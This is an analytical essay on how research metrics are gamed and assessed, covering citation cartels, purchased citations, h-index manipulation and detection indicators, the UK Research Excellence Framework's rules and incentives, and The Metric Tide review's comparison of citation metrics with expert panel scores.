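In 2009, several Brazilian journal editors set up a citation cartel. They published articles with hundreds of references to one another's journals, and each article avoided citing the journal it appeared in, according to a *Nature* account quoted by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research. The magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP* reports that one of the editors, Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva of the medical journal *Clinics*, later admitted the scheme and blamed Capes, the government agency that evaluates graduate programmes, for putting too much emphasis on impact factors. That emphasis gave Brazilian researchers a reason to send their best papers to foreign journals, which kept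 the impact factors of Brazilian journals low.

Suppose four journals have each published 200 articles in the past two years, and each journal's articles receive 200 citations this year, for an impact factor of 1.0. Each editor then publishes one long review article with 150 references, 50 to each of the other three journals. All the references are to articles from the past two years, because citations to older articles don't count toward the impact factor. These four reviews give each journal 150 extra citations and raise its impact factor to 350 / 200, or 1.75. A reader of any one of them would see an ordinary review with a long bibliography, and a check for journals that cite themselves would find nothing.

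Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factor, had traditionally looked for excessive self-citation. Times Higher Education's *Journal citation cartels on the rise* (2013) reports that in 2012 the company also began to look for "citation stacking", in which pairs of journals exchange large numbers of citations. Its program searched for concentrated bursts of citations from one journal to another. *Journals Guilty of Citation Inflation* (Palmer, 2013) reports that the company left 66 journals off its list in June 2013, 37 of them first-time offenders. The four Brazilian journals were among 14 suspended for stacking, according to Inside Higher Ed. Thomson Reuters planned to publish their impact factors again in 2014, a short penalty for a scheme that had run for about four years.

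Researchers can do the same without controlling a journal. Suppose ten mathematicians each write three papers a year, and every paper cites two papers by each of the other nine. Each member receives 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 citations a year from the group. That would put all ten at the top of a branch of mathematics where a respected researcher receives 40, though nobody would notice it in a branch of medicine where leading researchers receive thousands.

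### The trouble in mathematics

In November 2023 Clarivate, which now publishes the impact factor, dropped mathematics from its annual list of highly cited researchers. It explained that mathematicians publish and cite so little that small increases in either distort the analysis, which makes the field "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status and rewards". The International Mathematical Union (IMU) and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (ICIAM) set up a working group to investigate.

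The group's report, *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), discusses Clarivate's 2019 list, which included 89 mathematicians. Eleven gave their main affiliation as China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme, compared with three at Stanford. Edward Dunne, then executive editor of the database *Mathematical Reviews*, had found that only five of the 89 had ever won a major mathematics prize and that none worked in algebra or geometry. The shortage of prizewinners is weak evidence of cheating, since applied mathematicians legitimately attract more citations than algebraists. The affiliations are harder to explain innocently. Agricola and colleagues cite reports in the newspaper *El País* that some Saudi universities paid Spanish scientists to misstate their primary affiliation, and a Saudi university came second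 on the 2019 list.

In *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), the two unions jointly recommend that governments allocate money by expert assessment and stop relying on commercial journal rankings. They want universities to judge people by their best papers, discourage the use of citation metrics in hiring and promotion, and stop requiring a set number of papers for a PhD. They advise mathematicians to read the work they evaluate, cite what is relevant, "not more, not less", and resign publicly from editorial boards that go bad. The unions are wary of replacing the old metrics with new ones, which they think could make things better or worse.

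Nearly all of this advice is for people who are already honest. According to the recommendations, a mathematician who follows it will lose to a cartel wherever the employer still counts citations, so the request to employers matters most. Schilders (2026) presented the findings, in *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, to the Italian Mathematical Union in April 2026. His audience was mathematicians whose careers depend on passing citation thresholds.

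*Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, a European follow-up (Schubotz and Solovej, 2025), suggests that mathematicians could make more use of formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. That would keep many fabricated papers out of the literature, but it wouldn't do much about citation cartels, because checking a paper's proofs doesn't show whether anyone had a reason to cite the paper.

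### Buying citations

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* that a researcher can buy citations, whereas members of a cartel have to write papers to get them. The team chose Google Scholar, a free search engine that also gives each researcher a public profile with citation totals, because of the results of a survey they had sent to more than 30,000 academics at the ten highest-ranked universities. Most of those who replied said they considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of these took the figures mainly from Google Scholar.

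Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million profiles and picked out five that looked highly suspicious. They compared each with a researcher in the same field who had a similar career length and similar numbers of papers and citations. The suspicious researchers' citations had jumped in a single year, and 96% of that year's citations were missing from Scopus, a database that selects the journals it covers, compared with 43% for the comparison group. They then read the ten papers that cited each suspicious researcher most. For one researcher, all ten papers cited the same 45 articles. In 18 of the 50 papers, the references to the suspicious researcher appeared only in the bibliography, including 29 such references in a two-page paper.

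Ibrahim and colleagues traced some of these citations to a company that sold them. They invented a scientist, had a language model write 20 papers under the scientist's name, created a Google Scholar profile and contacted the company. They paid a small fee and received 50 citations within weeks. This shows that citations are for sale, but it doesn't show how many people buy them. The five profiles were chosen for being extreme, so five out of 1.6 million can't be used to estimate that number either.

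Since then, people have discovered other methods that don't require a fake paper. Besançon describes "sneaked references", which do not appear in the article. Someone on the journal's side adds them to the data that the publisher sends to Crossref, a registry from which many citation databases draw, and the article's authors may not know. To find them, a person has to compare the registry's record with the article. In an older trick, authors add references in white text on a white page, where only a machine will read them.

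### Raising an h-index cheaply

Someone who buys citations to raise their h-index has to choose which papers receive them. An index of h requires h papers with at least h citations each, and so at least h × h citations. A total of 100 citations can therefore support an h-index of at most 10.

| How 100 citations are spread | h-index | Citations / h² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 paper with 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 papers with 25 each | 4 | 6.25 |
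| 10 papers with 10 each | 10 | 1 |
| 20 papers with 5 each | 5 | 4 |

A paper adds at most 1 to its author's h-index, however many citations it receives, because citations beyond the hth don't count towards the index. A given number of citations therefore produces the highest h-index when they are spread evenly over h papers, with h citations each.

Real researchers are nowhere near that limit, and this is what makes the index easy to push up. Consider someone with twelve papers and 262 citations:

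| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 120 | 40 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The eighth paper has 8 citations and the ninth has only 7, so h is 8. To reach 10, the researcher needs one more citation to paper 7, two to paper 8, and three each to papers 9 and 10. Three new papers can supply these nine citations, which raise the citation total by 3% and h by 25%. To reach 12, the researcher needs 32 extra citations, spread over papers 6 to 12. Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50. Hirsch suggested an h of 10 to 12 for tenure, so a purchase of that size could take this researcher from below the range to the top of it. If all 50 went to paper 1 instead, h would stay at 8.

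Inflating an h-index takes more citations as a career advances. A researcher with exactly h papers cited h times each needs 2h + 1 more citations to raise the index by one, which is 21 citations at an index of 10 and 81 at an index of 40. Manipulation, like salami slicing, is therefore most effective early in a career. Organisations can have an h-index too, and some AI safety programmes report one.

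### Detecting orchestrated citations

Researchers who place citations this carefully have unusually few citations for their h-index, which can reveal the manipulation. In *Metrics to Detect Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Orchestration*, Evdaimon, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024) divide a researcher's citations by the square of the h-index, as in the last column of the table of 100 citations. They calculated this ratio for about 1.5 million authors with more than five papers and at least 1,000 citations. The median was 4.11, and 1% of authors were below 2.45. The researcher with twelve papers starts at 262 / 64, or 4.1, close to the median. After nine extra citations the ratio is 2.7, and after 32 it is 2.0, well inside the lowest 1%.

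This indicator has two limitations. First, Evdaimon and colleagues left out authors with fewer than 1,000 citations. That group includes most of the young researchers who stand to gain the most from cheating. Second, someone who knows about the ratio can raise it again. At an h-index of 12, our researcher could get back above 2.45 by adding 59 citations to the most famous paper. Anyone who can buy 50 citations can also buy these 59, which would not raise h but would make the profile look natural.

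Evdaimon and colleagues also count how many people supply half of a researcher's citations. They find the author whose papers cite the researcher most, set those papers aside, and repeat with the remaining papers until they have accounted for half the citations. Outside physics and astronomy, the median was 36 people, and the lowest 1% of authors had fewer than five. This method catches someone who relies on self-citation or a few friends, but it is worse at catching larger groups. Suppose each of our ten mathematicians also receives 20 citations a year from 20 different outsiders. Half of the total of 74 is 37, and each colleague supplies 6, so the count comes to seven, which is low but not in the lowest 1%.

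Ibrahim and colleagues propose their own indicator to detect when papers repeatedly cite the same researcher. It is the largest n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. The five suspicious researchers scored between 23 and 45, while 99% of scientists in a much larger database scored 12 or less. Some Nobel laureates scored above 40 because other people cite many of their papers together, but these bulk citations were a small share of their total. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore multiply the score by the share of a researcher's citations that come in bulk. After this adjustment, no laureate scored above 2, and four scientists already known from public scandals all scored above 5.

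### Honest groups that look like cartels

When Evdaimon and colleagues first looked for authors who owed half their citations to very few people, 73% of the lowest 1% on their indicator worked in physics and astronomy, most of them in nuclear and particle physics. Few were likely to be cheating. Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produce papers with very long author lists, and each paper cites the team's earlier ones, so a single colleague's name may be on half the papers that cite anyone in the team. When Evdaimon and colleagues excluded physics and astronomy, mathematicians and statisticians made up 0.7% of the authors but 9.4% of the lowest 1%. Some of them may belong to the groups that worried Clarivate, but the indicator gives the same score to people who may just work on problems that very few others understand.

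In *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026) ranked journals by influence within five broad subject areas. To make the comparison fairer, they paired each author who published mostly in the bottom quarter with one from the top quarter who had the same subject and a similar recent h-index, which gave 9,431 pairs. The authors in low-impact journals cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often and exchanged citations 4.7 times as often. The underlying rates are tiny, however. The average rate of citing co-authors was 0.40% in the low-impact group and 0.06% in the other.

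Spanakis and colleagues then flagged 277 authors whose citations were unusually dense and inward-looking. The largest connected group had 23 members and was shaped like a wheel, in which members at the rim cited those at the hub much more than they were cited in return. The citations came in bursts, especially in 2021 and 2024. One would expect this pattern from a group working to promote a few of its members, though a senior scientist whose former students all cite the same papers might produce a similar shape.

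Of the 277, 93.5% published mainly in low-impact journals. Spanakis and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method is precise, but the figure doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody established which of the 277 had done anything wrong. It is also high partly because they chose and weighted the warning signs by how well these separated the two groups of authors, and set the cut-off by what was normal in high-impact journals. The ten highest-scoring authors had a median of five papers, often in a regional journal such as one on Korean soil science. With so few papers, a couple of mutual citations between colleagues can produce an extreme rate. Spanakis and colleagues do say that the patterns don't prove misconduct, and that telling a cartel from a very specialised research group is a matter of probability.

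Even a good test will flag mostly innocent people if cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 authors belong to citation cartels, and an indicator flags 80 of them along with 2% of everyone else. That 2% is 198 people, so over 70% of those flagged are innocent. Abramo and colleagues describe a real case in which a published ranking of highly cited scientists seemed to show that 92% of one Italian researcher's citations in 2017 were self-citations. When they checked by hand, the true figure was under 25%. The ranking had counted every citation by any of her co-authors as a self-citation, and she usually wrote with a prolific colleague who cited himself a great deal.

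Subtracting the citations that come from a researcher's own circle doesn't solve the problem for small fields. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) offers a free tool that does this, and by default counts co-authors of co-authors as part of the circle. In a field of a few dozen people, that may be nearly everyone, so an honest specialist could be left with almost no citations. Alam says the scores describe where citations come from, not how good the work is, and that nobody should use them for hiring, promotion or funding.

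The citing papers are better evidence than any of these scores. A specialist's colleagues cite particular results and discuss them. The papers that Ibrahim and colleagues found often listed dozens of references that their text never mentioned, which a reader can notice in a few minutes. Evaluators can use an indicator to decide whose citations to check first, and ten citing papers per person may be enough.

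## The UK Research Excellence Framework

The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, starts with panels of experts reading and judging the work itself. Australia's formula, by contrast, left no room for anyone to read the research, and Italy's committees normally considered only candidates who had already passed the thresholds. The REF 2029 team, which is preparing the next exercise, says the results inform the allocation of around £2 billion of public money a year. The UK has run the REF twice, in 2014 and 2021, after a series of similar exercises that began in 1986. Universities found ways to exploit the 2014 rules, and the funding bodies have been rewriting them ever since.

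### From submission to money

A university can enter its research in 34 subject areas, called units of assessment, each with its own sub-panel of experts. REF 2029's *Main panel responsibilities* groups the sub-panels under four main panels: A for medicine and the life sciences, B for the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, C for the social sciences, and D for the arts and humanities. A submission usually covers roughly one department. It contains a pool of research outputs, a few case studies of impact outside academia, and a description of the research environment. Outputs have counted for less in each round.

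| Element | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Impact | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Environment | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Under REF 2029 (2025), a department must submit 2.5 outputs per full-time-equivalent member of research staff, with the total rounded to the nearest whole number. The university chooses which outputs to submit. They can be articles, books, datasets, software or policy reports, and the panels must not treat one form as better than another. A university can ask for a very large piece of work, such as a long book, to count as two outputs.

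Panel members rate each output for originality, significance and rigour. Four stars mean world-leading, three internationally excellent, two recognised internationally and one recognised nationally. Work below that standard is unclassified.

The funding bodies then use the star ratings to allocate money. In England, a four-star output gets four points, a three-star output gets one, and anything lower gets none. The formula multiplies the number of researchers by the average points per output and adjusts for the cost of the subject, since chemistry costs more than history. Impact and environment have their own shares of the money, which the funders divide in a similar way. The funders set the points independently of the panels and can change them between exercises.

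### Fifty slots

A department of 20 researchers has 50 slots for outputs. Suppose it would fill them with 20 four-star papers and 30 three-star ones, and one of its researchers considers splitting a four-star paper into three smaller papers, each worth three stars. The department could replace the four-star paper with one of the smaller papers, but the other two would be no better than the three-star papers it already has. In the table, the funder pays £7,500 a year for each unit of the funding score, a figure chosen only for illustration.

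| | One four-star paper | Three three-star papers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-star outputs submitted | 20 | 19 |
| Three-star outputs submitted | 30 | 31 |
| Average points per output | 2.20 | 2.14 |
| Funding score (average × 20 researchers) | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| The department's REF money per year | £330,000 | £321,000 |
| Payment for this work at Australia's 2002 rate | A$3,307 | A$9,921 |

Splitting the paper into three costs the department £9,000 a year under the REF, but would triple the payment under Australia's formula. Even a department with room to submit all three papers would lose under the REF, because three three-star papers earn three points in total and the original earned four.

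This result depends on the panel noticing that the pieces are weaker than the whole. If each piece also received four stars, two of them would replace three-star papers and the department's score would rise from 44.0 to 46.4. The rules offer some protection, because when two outputs in a submission share significant material, the panel counts that material only once. If the outputs aren't distinct enough, it treats them as one and leaves the other slot unclassified. A university could avoid this rule by submitting only one of the pieces, but then it would gain nothing from the split.

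The limit on slots also keeps the panels from having to read too many papers. If AI helped this department write 500 papers instead of 100, it would still submit 50. But somebody in the university would have to find the best 50, so some of the reading would move from the national panels to the department. And because the limit applies to the department rather than its staff, a researcher applying for jobs still gains from three papers if the people hiring count them.

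The REF still rewards co-authorship across universities. If a paper has authors at five universities, all five can submit it as a full output, as long as each university's author made a significant contribution. This may be a sensible way to encourage collaboration, but it also means that adding a colleague from another university can let a second university claim the same work.

### Whose papers count

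In the 2014 exercise, universities decided which researchers to enter, and each person normally needed four outputs. Newspapers and universities ranked departments by their average number of stars, so departments had a reason to leave out their weaker researchers.

In a hypothetical department of 25 researchers, 20 have two four-star and two three-star papers each, and the other five have four two-star papers each. The table shows how these 100 papers would score under each round's rules if the university chose its outputs well. All scores use England's points.

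| Rules | Researchers counted | Outputs | Average stars | Funding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | All 25 | 100 | 3.20 | 50 |
| 2014 | The best 20 | 80 | 3.50 | 50 |
| 2021 | All 25 | 63 | 3.56 | 71 |
| 2021 | 20, with five on teaching-only contracts | 50 | 3.80 | 68 |
| 2029 | All 25 | 63 | 3.63 | 73 |
| 2029 | 20, with five on teaching-only contracts | 50 | 3.80 | 68 |

Under the 2014 rules, the department lost no funding by leaving five people out, because two-star work earned none. Its average rose from 3.20 to 3.50, but being excluded could damage those five people's careers.

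Universities could gain more by hiring part-time researchers, because someone employed for a fifth of full time could submit four outputs, as many as a full-time colleague. In the run-up to the 2014 assessment, some universities hired well-known researchers, often from abroad, on one-fifth contracts. Suppose our department enters its best 20 people and adds five such researchers, each with four papers rated four-star. It pays for the equivalent of one extra full-time post. Its average rises to 3.60 and its funding score rises from 50 to 58.8, an increase of 18%.

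Universities could also get credit for a full-time researcher's past work by hiring that person. Coe, writing for the higher education site Wonkhe, recalls that in 2014 the institution employing a researcher on the census date got credit for all of that person's outputs, wherever they had done the work. A researcher with four excellent papers was therefore worth most to a new employer just before that date.

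The government asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the exercise. His report, *Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (2016), recommended that universities enter all research-active staff, that departments submit an average number of outputs per person, with some flexibility in how many came from each, and that researchers who moved leave their outputs behind. The funding bodies adopted most of this for 2021. Universities had to enter everyone with significant responsibility for research, and each person had to supply between one and five outputs. For staff on the smallest contracts, universities had to explain the person's connection with the department. The funding bodies compromised on portability by letting both the old and new universities submit the same output when a researcher moved. The Linguistics Association of Great Britain (LAGB 2018) noted that this was a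 transitional step towards ending portability.

Universities could no longer leave researchers out, but people on teaching-only contracts didn't count, so universities had a new reason to move researchers onto those contracts. As the table shows, moving the five weaker researchers would have lowered our department's funding score by about 4% but raised its average from 3.56 to 3.80. Teaching-only contracts became more common in the years before 2021. Universities had other reasons for using them, including growing student numbers, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase the REF caused.

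The table also shows why headlines about rising quality call for caution. The 100 papers are the same in every row, but the average goes up because later rules require fewer outputs and give the university more choice. The funding score goes up too, though a department gains money only if its score rises faster than other departments' scores. Nationally, panels gave four stars to 22% of outputs in 2014 and 36% in 2021. British research may have improved over that period, but the rule changes would have raised scores anyway.

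### What changes in 2029

REF 2029 goes further in separating people from papers. Universities will no longer submit a list of staff, and nobody has to supply an output. The rules recommend a maximum of five outputs per person in a department's submission, but a university may exceed that if it explains why. According to Cross's *Clear and collaborative REF 2029*, the funding bodies restored the recommended maximum because universities wanted a safeguard against submissions that relied on a few people. Each department must also explain how well its chosen outputs represent its research. Panels won't score that explanation directly, but they will use it when judging the research environment.

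An output is now credited to the university that made the research possible. The university must have employed one of the authors for at least a fifth of full time, for at least 12 months, in a job that involves research. The author must have worked there when the output was published or, for most outputs, while doing the research in the two years before publication. This mostly stops universities from hiring researchers to claim papers they have already published, but researchers who write long books or do other slow projects can still take work from the previous five years to a new employer. A university could also still hire someone for one day a week shortly before several papers appear, though it would have to show that it had enabled the research.

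If a university makes a researcher compulsorily redundant, it can't submit work that person publishes afterwards. It may submit work published before the person left, but must publish its policy for doing so.

These details come from guidance of December 2025 and January 2026. The final guidance and panel criteria followed on 11 November 2026, with submissions due in November 2028. In *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, Roberts (2026) says the two run to about 531 pages combined and that the new material on outputs mostly adds practical detail to earlier decisions. One addition is a statement of up to 300 words for an output whose research contribution isn't obvious from the work itself, which should help with software and datasets.

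The final criteria allow citation data only in some subjects. According to Roberts, panels A and B will use it in different ways, one sub-panel in C will use it, and panel D won't. The REF may use AI for internal administration, but people will judge quality. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that Catriona Firth of Research England, the English funding body, thinks too much money is at stake to try AI tools in the REF. Firth said that even the exercise after 2029 wouldn't adopt anything radically different without testing it first, and expected "social acceptability" to be a large challenge. Researchers have also tested whether citations or AI could reproduce the panels' scores.

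The REF can also assess unpublished research. A university may submit a confidential report that it produced for a company, government body or other sponsor if the sponsor agrees in advance. Panel members sign a confidentiality agreement, and the university can name any who have a conflict of interest. The REF leaves the report out of the published list of submissions and destroys its copy after the assessment. Security-classified work needs the REF director's advance permission and assessors with the right clearance. A department can therefore get credit for a sensitive report while keeping it secret, but outsiders can't check the panel's verdict.

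The funding bodies dropped several plans. An early proposal would have required separate written statements about outputs and impact, and Coe notes that removing them left the whole 55% dependent on the outputs themselves. Research England considered different tracks through the REF for different English universities, then abandoned the idea. A later proposal would have let institutions that submit in only one subject write one environment statement instead of two. REF 2029 (2026) confirmed in November that this had also been dropped, after a survey of universities.

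### Impact case studies

A department of 20 staff submits three impact case studies, which together make up 25% of its score. Its 50 outputs make up 55%, so each case study counts as much as seven or eight outputs.

REF 2029 (2025) defines impact as a change or benefit beyond academia, in areas such as the economy, health, public policy or the environment. This includes preventing harm or reducing a risk, but not influencing other researchers. For 2029, the impact must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028. Panels give no credit for future benefits. The department must have produced the research behind the impact since the start of 2008. The funding bodies dropped the requirement that this research be of at least two-star quality, which they thought was burdensome and unfair to useful local work.

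The university has up to 2,200 words to describe the research, explain how it led to the change, and say who benefited and by how much. It can list six references to the research and ten sources outside the university that could confirm its claims, such as official reports or statements from the people who benefited. The panel scores the case for reach and significance. Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact* describes reach as the extent and diversity of the beneficiaries, and significance as how much better off they are.

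The panel normally scores a case study without looking at those ten sources. They are for auditors, who will examine only a proportion of cases, plus any that a panel asks them to check. The guidance tells panels to judge what the text contains, without following its links, gathering other material or relying on members' own knowledge. This treats universities equally and keeps the work manageable, but it also means that a case study's claims may never be checked against the evidence. The risk of an audit should deter fabrication, but it does less to deter exaggeration, since a genuine letter from a grateful official can still overstate how much a piece of research mattered.

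#### Choosing the successes

Universities are supposed to submit their strongest examples, and the guidance says that these need not be representative of the department's research. A department of 100 researchers must submit six case studies. Suppose two departments of this size have each completed 100 projects, one per researcher, and that 6 projects changed something outside academia in the first department and 30 did in the second. Both can submit six successes, and if the cases are equally impressive, both will get the same score. Assessors could not tell from the case studies that the second department had five times as many successes. The more projects a department has for each case study it must submit, the less assessors can learn about the rest from its best few.

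Failures don't appear at all, because a department has no reason to mention a policy that its research supported but a later government reversed, or an intervention that did harm. This may not matter much to a government that wants to show taxpayers what research can achieve. But it matters a great deal to anyone estimating what the next million pounds will achieve, which depends on how often projects fail as well as on how good the successes are.

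The number of case studies required rises in steps, which can also give departments a reason to limit how many researchers they enter. A department with 19.9 researchers needs two case studies, and one with 20 needs three. If the third would be weak, the department might do better to stay just below the threshold. In 2014, when universities could choose whom to enter, they could do this by leaving out a researcher or two.

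#### Who caused the change?

To qualify, research must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, so that without it the impact would not have happened or would have been much smaller. If the panel decides that it did not, the case study is unclassified. The test is demanding but reasonable, since it is based on what would have happened without the research. It produces odd results when several pieces of research lead to the same change.

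Suppose a health ministry changes its advice after trials at five universities, and any three of the trials would have persuaded it. The ministry would still have acted if any one trial had been missing, so the test, strictly applied, gives credit to none of the five, although together they caused the change. Now suppose the ministry would have acted only on all five. Each university can truthfully say that the advice would not have changed without its trial, and the rules let all five submit the same impact without dividing the credit. Someone who added up the benefits claimed in the case studies would count this one five times.

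In practice, panels have to accept a looser link between research and impact. The guidance allows for indirect routes, such as research that influenced other research which then had an effect. It also covers expert advice, but a professor who advises a minister must show that the advice, or the appointment as an adviser, was based at least partly on the department's research. Otherwise universities could claim credit for any advice given by a well-connected member of staff. Even then, the minister may have heard the same advice from many people, and a letter of thanks won't show whether the outcome would have been different without the professor.

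An effect is easier to attribute to research when few steps connect the two. If a hospital adopts a test that one department invented, there are records of when it started using the test and how patients fared before and after. When research changes how officials think about a problem, there are more steps between the research and its effect, and they are harder to document, even if the eventual effect is larger. A university with both kinds of case will probably submit the hospital test, and a department planning for the next REF may start to prefer that kind of research.

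Case studies have an important advantage over citation counts because each contains a claim about a specific change. The REF publishes most of them, so a sceptic can check the claim with the organisation involved, such as a hospital. Departments can also use them to get credit for work that few academics cite. If someone checks them, case studies are good evidence that some of a department's research was useful, but they are poor evidence of how useful its research is on average.

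### The reward for good writing

When assessors rely on a written account, universities have a reason to employ good writers. *Writing impact case studies* (Reichard et al., 2020) compared the language of high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from 2014. The high-scoring ones described benefits more specifically, linked causes to effects more explicitly, and expressed less uncertainty than academics usually do. This may be partly because strong impact gives writers more specifics to report, which makes it easier to describe clearly. But assessors who reward confidence will also encourage universities to hide common doubts about whether their research caused the benefits.

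In REF 2029, the assessment of the research environment will rely more on written accounts. In June 2023, the funding bodies proposed an element called People, Culture and Environment, which was to count for 25% and use a tightly defined questionnaire. Forty institutions piloted it, and Coe reports that the larger ones scored better simply because they had more evidence to draw on. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, paused preparations for the REF in September 2025. By December, the element had become Strategy, People and Research Environment, with a weight of 20%.

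Haldane (2026) describes the result in *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*, a column in the newsletter *Research Agenda*. There will be one statement of 10,000 words for the whole institution and another for each department. The institution's statement accounts for 60% of the environment score, and so for 12% of the total score in every subject the university enters. For a department of 20, it counts as much as 11 outputs, which gives universities a strong reason to have their best writers work on it for months.

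Universities must support each section of these statements with indicators, but they can choose from a long list that includes staff surveys, contract types, success in winning grants, and data on bullying. Haldane expects them to include as much as possible. They can also leave out whatever looks bad. If a university's staff survey improved but its record on short-term contracts got worse, it can write about only the survey. The panels will receive some standard figures that universities can't select, such as research income and the number of doctorates awarded, but the panels can learn little from these about how a university treats its staff.

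Nigel Thrift, a former vice-chancellor of Warwick, had warned that narratives were a "particularly unreliable means of judging things". Stroobants and Theunissen (2026), in *In the final REF guidance, the devil is not in the detail*, are more sympathetic to them. They welcome the templates' questions about what universities learned and where progress was limited. But they worry that the star-level descriptions don't clearly reward the answers, and that universities will invest in whatever they think assessors reward. They also ask whose reflections the panels will read, since managers may consider a training scheme a success when researchers have no time to attend it.

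The alternative was the tight questionnaire, with the same indicators for every university. Good writing would have had less influence on the assessment, but universities would have had fixed numbers to aim at, with the problems Campbell and Goodhart described. The questionnaire would also have required more data collection, which the funding bodies were trying to reduce.

### What it costs and what it changes

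REF 2014 cost £246 million, according to the official estimate in Technopolis Group's *REF Accountability Review* (2015). That was about 2.4% of the £10.2 billion that the funding bodies expected to allocate based on the results. Universities bore most of the cost, mainly in staff time spent choosing outputs and preparing submissions. The impact element alone cost them about £55 million, or nearly £8,000 for each of the 6,975 case studies.

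Technopolis estimated that REF 2021 cost £471 million, an average of £3 million per institution. If the results guide seven years of funding at £2 billion a year, that is about 3.4% of the money. Part of the increase since 2014 reflects inflation and the rule that universities must enter everyone with significant responsibility for research, which raised the number of researchers from about 52,000 to 76,000 full-time equivalents. The cost per researcher still rose from roughly £4,700 to £6,200, even though the exercise required fewer outputs than before. To choose the best 2.5 outputs per person from a larger pool, universities also have to read and grade the ones they don't submit.

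A cost of 3% or 4% seems modest for a process that has experts read the work, and small changes to the rules are unlikely to reduce it much. Universities compete for a fixed sum, so each has a reason to keep spending on its submission as long as that might win it money from the others. Roberts thinks the 2029 guidance is a genuine attempt to reduce the burden but may reduce it only marginally.

The best evidence that these exercises change research comes from before the REF. *UK Research Assessment Exercises* (Moed, 2008) examined almost 20 years of British publications. Before the 1992 exercise, which asked universities for their total number of publications, British scientists published substantially more. The 1996 exercise shifted the emphasis from quantity to quality, and scientists gradually moved to more highly cited journals. Between 1997 and 2000, universities increased the number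 of staff who counted as active researchers, apparently by encouraging people to write papers together, but their joint output per person did not grow.

Co-authorship was growing around the world in those years, so the last of these patterns may owe little to the assessment. But no single trend easily explains why researchers first published more and then moved to better-cited journals, each time in line with what the next exercise would reward. It is harder to say whether the research improved, because researchers could have moved to better-cited journals either by doing better work or by submitting the same work to different journals.

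Stern's review received a more serious complaint, that the REF discourages risky projects and work that crosses disciplines. The REF does create this incentive, because a researcher whose ambitious project fails may have nothing to submit. Such a failure was especially damaging in 2014, when everyone needed four outputs. Under the 2029 rules, a researcher can spend all eight years on one difficult problem and submit nothing, as long as colleagues produce enough outputs for the department's submission. Universities will decide whether to allow this, and a head of department who is short of four-star papers may refuse.

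## The Metric Tide: whether numbers can replace expert panels

Universities spent £212 million preparing their submissions to REF 2014, and the panel members' time cost another £19 million. Commercial databases already held citation counts for most of the submitted papers. In April 2014, while the panels were still assessing submissions, the universities and science minister, David Willetts, announced an independent review of how far metrics could be used in research assessment.

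A pilot in 2008 and 2009 found citation data too unreliable to use in a formula, though possibly helpful to expert panels. By 2014, according to *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015), there was more pressure to audit public spending on research and much more data to do it with. James Wilsdon, a professor of science policy, and his steering group spent 15 months on the review that produced the report. They received 153 responses to their call for evidence and obtained a large statistical comparison of metrics with the panels' scores. They concluded that metrics "should support, not supplant, expert judgement".

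The Metric Tide argued against replacing panels with metrics partly because people game indicators and academics trust peer review more. It also warned that introducing metrics saves money only if peer review is then cut back. The statistical comparison tested whether citations and panels picked out the same research. If they did, these arguments would be somewhat weaker.

### Fifteen indicators against the panels' scores

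The comparison appeared in a supplementary report, *The Metric Tide* (2015), by the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE). HEFCE had the star ratings of individual papers, with the names removed, whereas earlier researchers had only departmental results. It matched 149,670 of about 191,000 outputs to 15 indicators, including citations, journal measures, number of authors, downloads and tweets. Each record was one author's submission of one paper, so a paper that two people submitted appeared twice.

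HEFCE measured the agreement between each indicator and the panels' scores by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put papers in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. No indicator reached 0.4 across all subjects and years. Raw citation counts scored 0.25, tweets 0.09 and downloads −0.02. The two highest scores, 0.34 and 0.33, were for measures of the journal a paper appeared in. Wilsdon and colleagues nevertheless told hiring committees not to use journal-level metrics. Good journals may select good papers, or the journal's name may have impressed panel members, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

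Citation counts correlated more strongly with the panels' scores for older papers, which had had more time to be cited. The correlation was 0.38 for papers from 2008 and 0.15 for papers from 2013. The next table therefore uses only 2008 papers, except in the column on coverage. HEFCE predicted four stars for papers with 41 or more citations.

| Subject | Outputs HEFCE could match, all years | Correlation of citations with stars | Share of predictions that were right | Share of four-star papers found |
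|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 99% | 0.68 | 49% | 93% |
| Physics | 99% | 0.61 | 51% | 87% |
| Computer science | 91% | 0.48 | 70% | 33% |
| Economics | 91% | 0.33 | 79% | 17% |
| Mathematics | 93% | 0.29 | 49% | 21% |
| History | 37% | 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| Philosophy | 60% | −0.09 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns somewhat understate how well citations predict panel scores, because 41 citations is a lot for a mathematician but not for a medical researcher. Across all subjects, 51% of the papers above the cut-off had four stars, compared with 24% of all papers from that year. Citations therefore helped predict the panels' scores, but a funder who relied on them would still have been wrong about half the papers it picked. Even in its strongest subject, no indicator was right more than three times out of four.

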